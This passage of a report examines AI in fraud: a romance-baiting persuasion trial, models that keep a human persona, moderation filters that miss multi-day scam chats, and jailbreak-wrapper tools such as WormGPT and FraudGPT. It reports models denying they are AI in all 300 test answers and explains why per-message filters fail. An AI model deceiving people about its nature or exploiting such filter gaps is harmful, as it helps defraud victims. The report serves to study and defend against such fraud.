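Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. Because both partners asked the same 22 people, the p-value depends on how many agreed to one request and refused the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. With any less overlap, p is between 0.07 and 0.18, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve and had mentioned two days earlier. Some participants may have installed the model's app as a favor to a friend rather than because they trusted the model more.

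The request is relevant because victims of romance-baiting also have to start using an unfamiliar app or website at an online friend's suggestion, and the trial shows that a model can persuade some people to do this. It can't show how many would then send money. Installing a free app is easy to undo and puts much less at risk. Unlike real victims, participants also had good reason to think the app was safe, because their partners had introduced themselves as part of the university study team.

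People also resist more when money is at stake. One victim told the researchers that they had refused to invest for a long time and had said plainly that it was risky. The scammer praised their caution, apologized, and suggested a smaller step. Specialists handle this kind of doubt in the sinker, and the trial never tested the model on it. The 46% is therefore not a conversion rate, and multiplying it by an average loss would not give a valid estimate of the damage.

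The trial also didn't test the start of a scam. Participants had agreed to chat every day, while most people who get a message from a wrong number presumably ignore it. The results exclude the ten people who dropped out, although the researchers say they left for lack of time or interest.

### Why safety filters miss these chats

The companies that made the models used in the trial train them to admit to being an AI, but an instruction to stay in character was enough to override this. The researchers gave the same persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five questions about being an AI, repeating each question 20 times. The models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers.

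They also tested three filters that developers use to screen messages. For this they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting chats covering only the hook and the line, and the same number of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. The table shows the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

| Filter | Tax scams | Shopping scams | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chats |
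|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting chats behind the 18.8% and found that every flag was a mistake. The OpenAI filter, for example, had classified a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. That filter and Perspective are designed to detect abusive language, which explains why they missed the other scams too. Llama Guard does check for fraud, but these chats contained none yet. As with phishing emails, a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect the sender's intentions.

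Gressel and colleagues suggest examining whole conversations for warning signs, such as intimacy that develops very fast and is followed by talk of money. But hardly anyone sees the whole conversation. An AI company sees only the part its model writes, and if a human specialist takes over for the sinker, the company never sees the talk of money. Gangs also move victims to encrypted apps early on so that the dating site where they met can't see the rest.

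The researchers also suggest that users test a suspicious partner with tasks that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such a test might have caught the model in the trial, but the list of these tasks is getting shorter. It also wouldn't catch a trafficked worker who pastes in replies from ChatGPT, because the worker can solve the puzzle.

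## Use by criminals and states, cloned voices, and the legal response

The workers in the scam compounds used ordinary ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023, sellers on criminal forums were offering specialized chatbots that would supposedly write phishing emails and malware without refusing.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT was the first to become famous. According to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*, its seller announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and began selling it in June. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* gives the price as $100 for a month's access or $5,000 for a private setup. WormGPT was built on GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 that anyone with a suitable computer could have run for free, so buyers were paying for convenience.

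WormGPT closed in August 2023. The next day another seller was advertising a replacement called Evil-GPT for ten dollars, according to the security company SOCRadar.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, reproduce a post from people who said they had developed one of these products. Hughes and colleagues withhold the product's name, but it ran on GPT-J-6B and left the market quickly, which fits WormGPT. The developers complained that the press had exaggerated what they sold. They said it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking the real ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards).

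FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, priced at $90 to $200 a month. Its seller claimed thousands of sales, which Trustwave's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* treats as a pretense. DarkOwl's *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* reports that by early August a user of the Russian-language forum XSS was telling others not to buy it and offering to prove that it didn't work. It isn't clear what model FraudGPT originally used. The security company Rapid7 describes the current version as a basic wrapper around jailbroken mainstream models, which means it passes the buyer's request to someone else's chatbot.

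Many of the other products were wrappers too. Lin (2024) lists some whose sellers openly described them as jailbreak prompts, and Hughes and colleagues cite work by Lin's team that traced 212 criminal services to eight underlying services. Most of this market was therefore resale. According to SOCRadar, many of the tools answered illegal requests with disclaimers that revealed they ran on ChatGPT. Those buyers were swindled, because they had paid to avoid refusals. WormGPT seems to have been a real but overpriced product.

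Rapid7 also calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy and says buyers use it to research targets and write spear phishing emails. Hughes and colleagues, however, found hardly any discussion of people using such tools successfully. Rapid7 sells protection against these threats, so its account needs more evidence.

### What criminals say on forums

The best evidence on adoption comes from the same paper by Hughes and colleagues. They searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words and found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them.

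They found that criminals were very interested in AI, but that it had done little to change what they could do. Experienced programmers used chatbots to save time on routine code, while beginners got little out of them and were better off with the ready-made scripts already on the forums. AI had caught on mainly in work that was already heavily automated and brought small returns, such as ad-funded spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people had to do a lot of editing and supervision to keep the platforms from banning them.

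Safeguards also seemed to work better than their reputation suggests. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. They could still jailbreak downloadable models, but these were slower and less capable.

The study provides less evidence about spear phishing than its size suggests. Of the 3,203 threads, 2,603 came from a sample that a language model had identified as being about AI-assisted coding, and only 600 came from broader sampling, although one researcher also read many more discussions less formally. Hughes and colleagues say that the data offer little direct insight into corporate fraud. Forum members discussed voice cloning and fake video mostly in response to news stories, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups are the ones using them.

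Such groups don't need public forums. The study excludes invitation-only groups and private chats, and criminals with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. That argument is good for specialized software but weaker for ordinary chatbots, which criminals can use without any such trade. A survey of hacking forums could easily have missed the use of ChatGPT in the scam compounds. The data also end before 2026, when the available models became much more capable.

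### More attempts, better attempts or new attackers

A more recent report seems to contradict the forum study. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. But the weaknesses the attackers exploited weren't new, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

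These attacks were on computer systems, through weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, so they aren't evidence that phishing has increased. But they show how quickly the situation can change, since the rise began nine months after the forum data ended.

The two sources also measure different things. AI could let existing criminals make more attempts, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or bring in people who lacked the skill. Evidence for one of these effects is often presented as evidence for "uplift" in general.

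The strongest case is for an increase in attempts. Messages cost cents, forum users were already using AI to produce spam in bulk, and the NCSC has seen the same pattern in hacking. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* says the agency judged it "highly likely" in a November 2026 report that AI would increase the efficiency and scale of hostile activity, including social engineering, although this is a forecast rather than a count of fraudulent messages.

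Whether AI makes a criminal's attempts more effective depends on what the criminal was doing before. Judging by the Braunschweig results, a gang that used to send everyone the same email would get more clicks by switching to AI, while a skilled spear phisher might get fewer but save time, though nobody has measured this in real crime.

There is least evidence that AI is creating new attackers. Hazell's project suggested that novices could produce spear phishing emails, but Hughes and colleagues saw no sign of beginners becoming capable criminals with AI's help. Most of their evidence on beginners concerns programming, which is harder than asking an AI for an email, so AI may have lowered the barrier more for phishing than for malware.

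The disagreement is about what limited fraud before AI. If it was the time needed to write to each victim, as Herley's argument implies, automating the messages should lead to much larger losses. Hughes and colleagues think the obstacles are mostly routine tasks such as administration and getting the money out, in which case AI would increase messages much more than theft. AI can also make fraud harder. Some romance scammers on the forums complained that people had become more suspicious of automated chat and that potential victims were talking to AI companions instead.

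### State-backed groups

Spies have less need to turn an attack into money, because a stolen password may be all they want. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that groups linked to Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models to help with phishing. In February 2026 Google reported that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, had used the company's Gemini model to look up official email addresses. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography to work out a persona the target might respond to, which is close to what Hazell did with the MPs. OpenAI said in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to move faster, and that its models weren't giving them new offensive abilities. But each company can't see what a group does with a rival's model or a downloaded one, and it usually can't tell whether anyone sent an email its model helped write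 or whether the target clicked.

### The video call at Arup

The best-documented corporate case did not depend on a chatbot. In January 2024, scammers took HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The police described the case without naming the company. Arup identified itself as the victim later that year and confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", as quoted in Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

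The scam began in mid-January, when an employee in the finance department received an ordinary phishing message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The sender said that a secret transaction had to be carried out. The secrecy gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about it.

The employee then joined a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several other people, according to the police briefing reported by Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*. The scammers had made the fakes from video and audio publicly available online. Police told AFP that some of it came from YouTube, according to HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

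The scammers had recorded everything on the call beforehand, so no one they impersonated could answer a question. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says there was no real interaction. The fake officer gave instructions and made an excuse to end the meeting, and the scammers sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. A police officer quoted in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* pointed out that employees tend not to interrupt their bosses, so a one-sided meeting didn't look strange.

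Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers, averaging HK$13.3 million each, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters, according to China Daily (2024). Calling headquarters before the first transfer, on a number he already had, would have stopped the fraud. A company can require such a call before every large payment, so that catching fraud doesn't depend on one employee becoming suspicious.

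The Hong Kong police also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head or answer questions that test their identity. Either would have worked here, since a recording can't respond. These checks are less reliable against newer tools. In early 2025, a forum user quoted by Hughes and colleagues claimed to be cloning voices in real time and occasionally holding live video calls with a fake face. Calling the person back on a known number works however good the fake is.

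AI supplied the faces and voices at Arup, but the scammers still had to find someone who could make payments, choose a pretext, set up the bank accounts and move the money. The impersonation can also be much simpler. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (October 2026) reported that scammers posing as a company's chairman on WhatsApp had persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for a fake acquisition.

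### Cloned voices and the loss figures

Scammers use the same trick on families on a smaller scale. They clone a relative's voice and call or leave a message about an emergency that requires money at once. Victims pay because they are afraid, rather than because a boss told them to, as at Arup.

In 2026, a Hong Kong man received a WhatsApp voice message that matched his father's voice and way of speaking and asked for an urgent transfer of HK$1 million. The scammers kept asking for money until he had sent all his savings, HK$10 million (US$1.27 million), according to *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026). Voice messages suit this kind of fraud because scammers can prepare each one in advance and don't have to hold a conversation. The article recommends that families agree on a secret codeword. Calling the father would also have exposed the scam if he had answered.

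It is hard to say how common such cases are. In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, around 4% of all reported losses. The AI total covers many kinds of fraud, including fake investments, so most of it has nothing to do with calls to families. It also depends on victims recognizing AI. Someone who still believes the voice was real won't mention cloning, and someone fooled by a good human impersonator may blame AI. Many victims never report the crime.

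Police figures for phone fraud have the same problem. *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (Yau, 2026) reports that Hong Kong recorded 3,766 phone scams from January to May 2026, under a headline announcing a 46% rise. Many cases in the crackdown were "guess who I am" calls, in which the caller gets the victim to suggest a name and then claims to be that person. This trick is older than voice cloning and works without it, so a rise in such calls is not evidence of AI use.

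Total losses do not show how much AI contributes to fraud. Hong Kong's losses from technology crime rose 18% in the first seven months of 2025, to HK$3.6 billion, even though the number of cases fell. Kong reports in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* that police linked this to criminals using AI to find wealthier targets. The police may be right, but a few very large frauds would produce the same pattern.

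Counts of confirmed cases are much lower. The legislator who prompted the Hong Kong government's reply had cited a study claiming that deepfake scams in the city rose tenfold year on year in the first quarter of 2024. The police, who had kept separate statistics since 2023, had received three cases in total, one of them in that quarter. The study may have used a broader definition, and the police surely missed some cases, but a tenfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting number.

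### The law in December 2026

All these frauds were already illegal, because taking money by deception is a crime with or without a cloned voice. Laws about AI therefore mostly add duties for people and companies that the authorities can find.

The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally forbids robocalls with artificial or recorded voices unless the recipient has agreed to them. The ruling therefore still allows companies to use cloned voices in calls to customers who have consented.

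The FCC's first major case over a cloned voice involved calls made a few weeks earlier, before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had used a false caller ID, and in September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million under the law against caller ID fraud rather than its new ruling. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to check the caller's right to use the number. A state jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

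Investigators could trace those calls through an American phone company to an American consultant. A scammer abroad can use false details and throwaway accounts, and the FCC has no practical way to collect a fine from someone it can't identify. It has more power over the companies that bring foreign calls into the American network, which it can fine or cut off, but those measures don't stop messages sent over WhatsApp.

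The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule against impersonation that took effect in April 2024. It forbids falsely posing as a government agency or a business, including a company's officers, and lets the FTC seek refunds and fines in federal court. Refunds are possible only if an American court can reach the money. The rule covers a scammer who poses as a company's chief financial officer, but not one who poses as the victim's grandson. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals.

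Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and to mark synthetic audio, images and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must say that it is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties and allows fines for breaching them of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

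A scammer won't add the label. The marking duty could still help if the major AI companies comply, because a phone or video service could then check for the mark and warn the user. It helps less when the scammer uses a downloaded model and removes the marking. The chatbot duty has a similar gap. If a gang built its own chat software around a commercial model, as the researchers did in the romance-baiting trial, the gang itself would probably be responsible for telling victims they were talking to an AI.

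Some newer laws target the person who commits the fraud. A 2025 Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake with fraudulent intent, and a felony if the purpose is to take someone's money. Prosecutors no longer have to wait for a victim to pay before bringing charges, though they still need to be able to arrest the offender.

In October 2024, Hong Kong's police broke up a triad-run syndicate whose members were within their reach. It had used deepfakes in online dating to lure people into cryptocurrency investments, in a case involving more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong government. The police needed no special law on deepfakes. In the Arup case, they had five local bank accounts to follow but were still investigating five months after the fraud.
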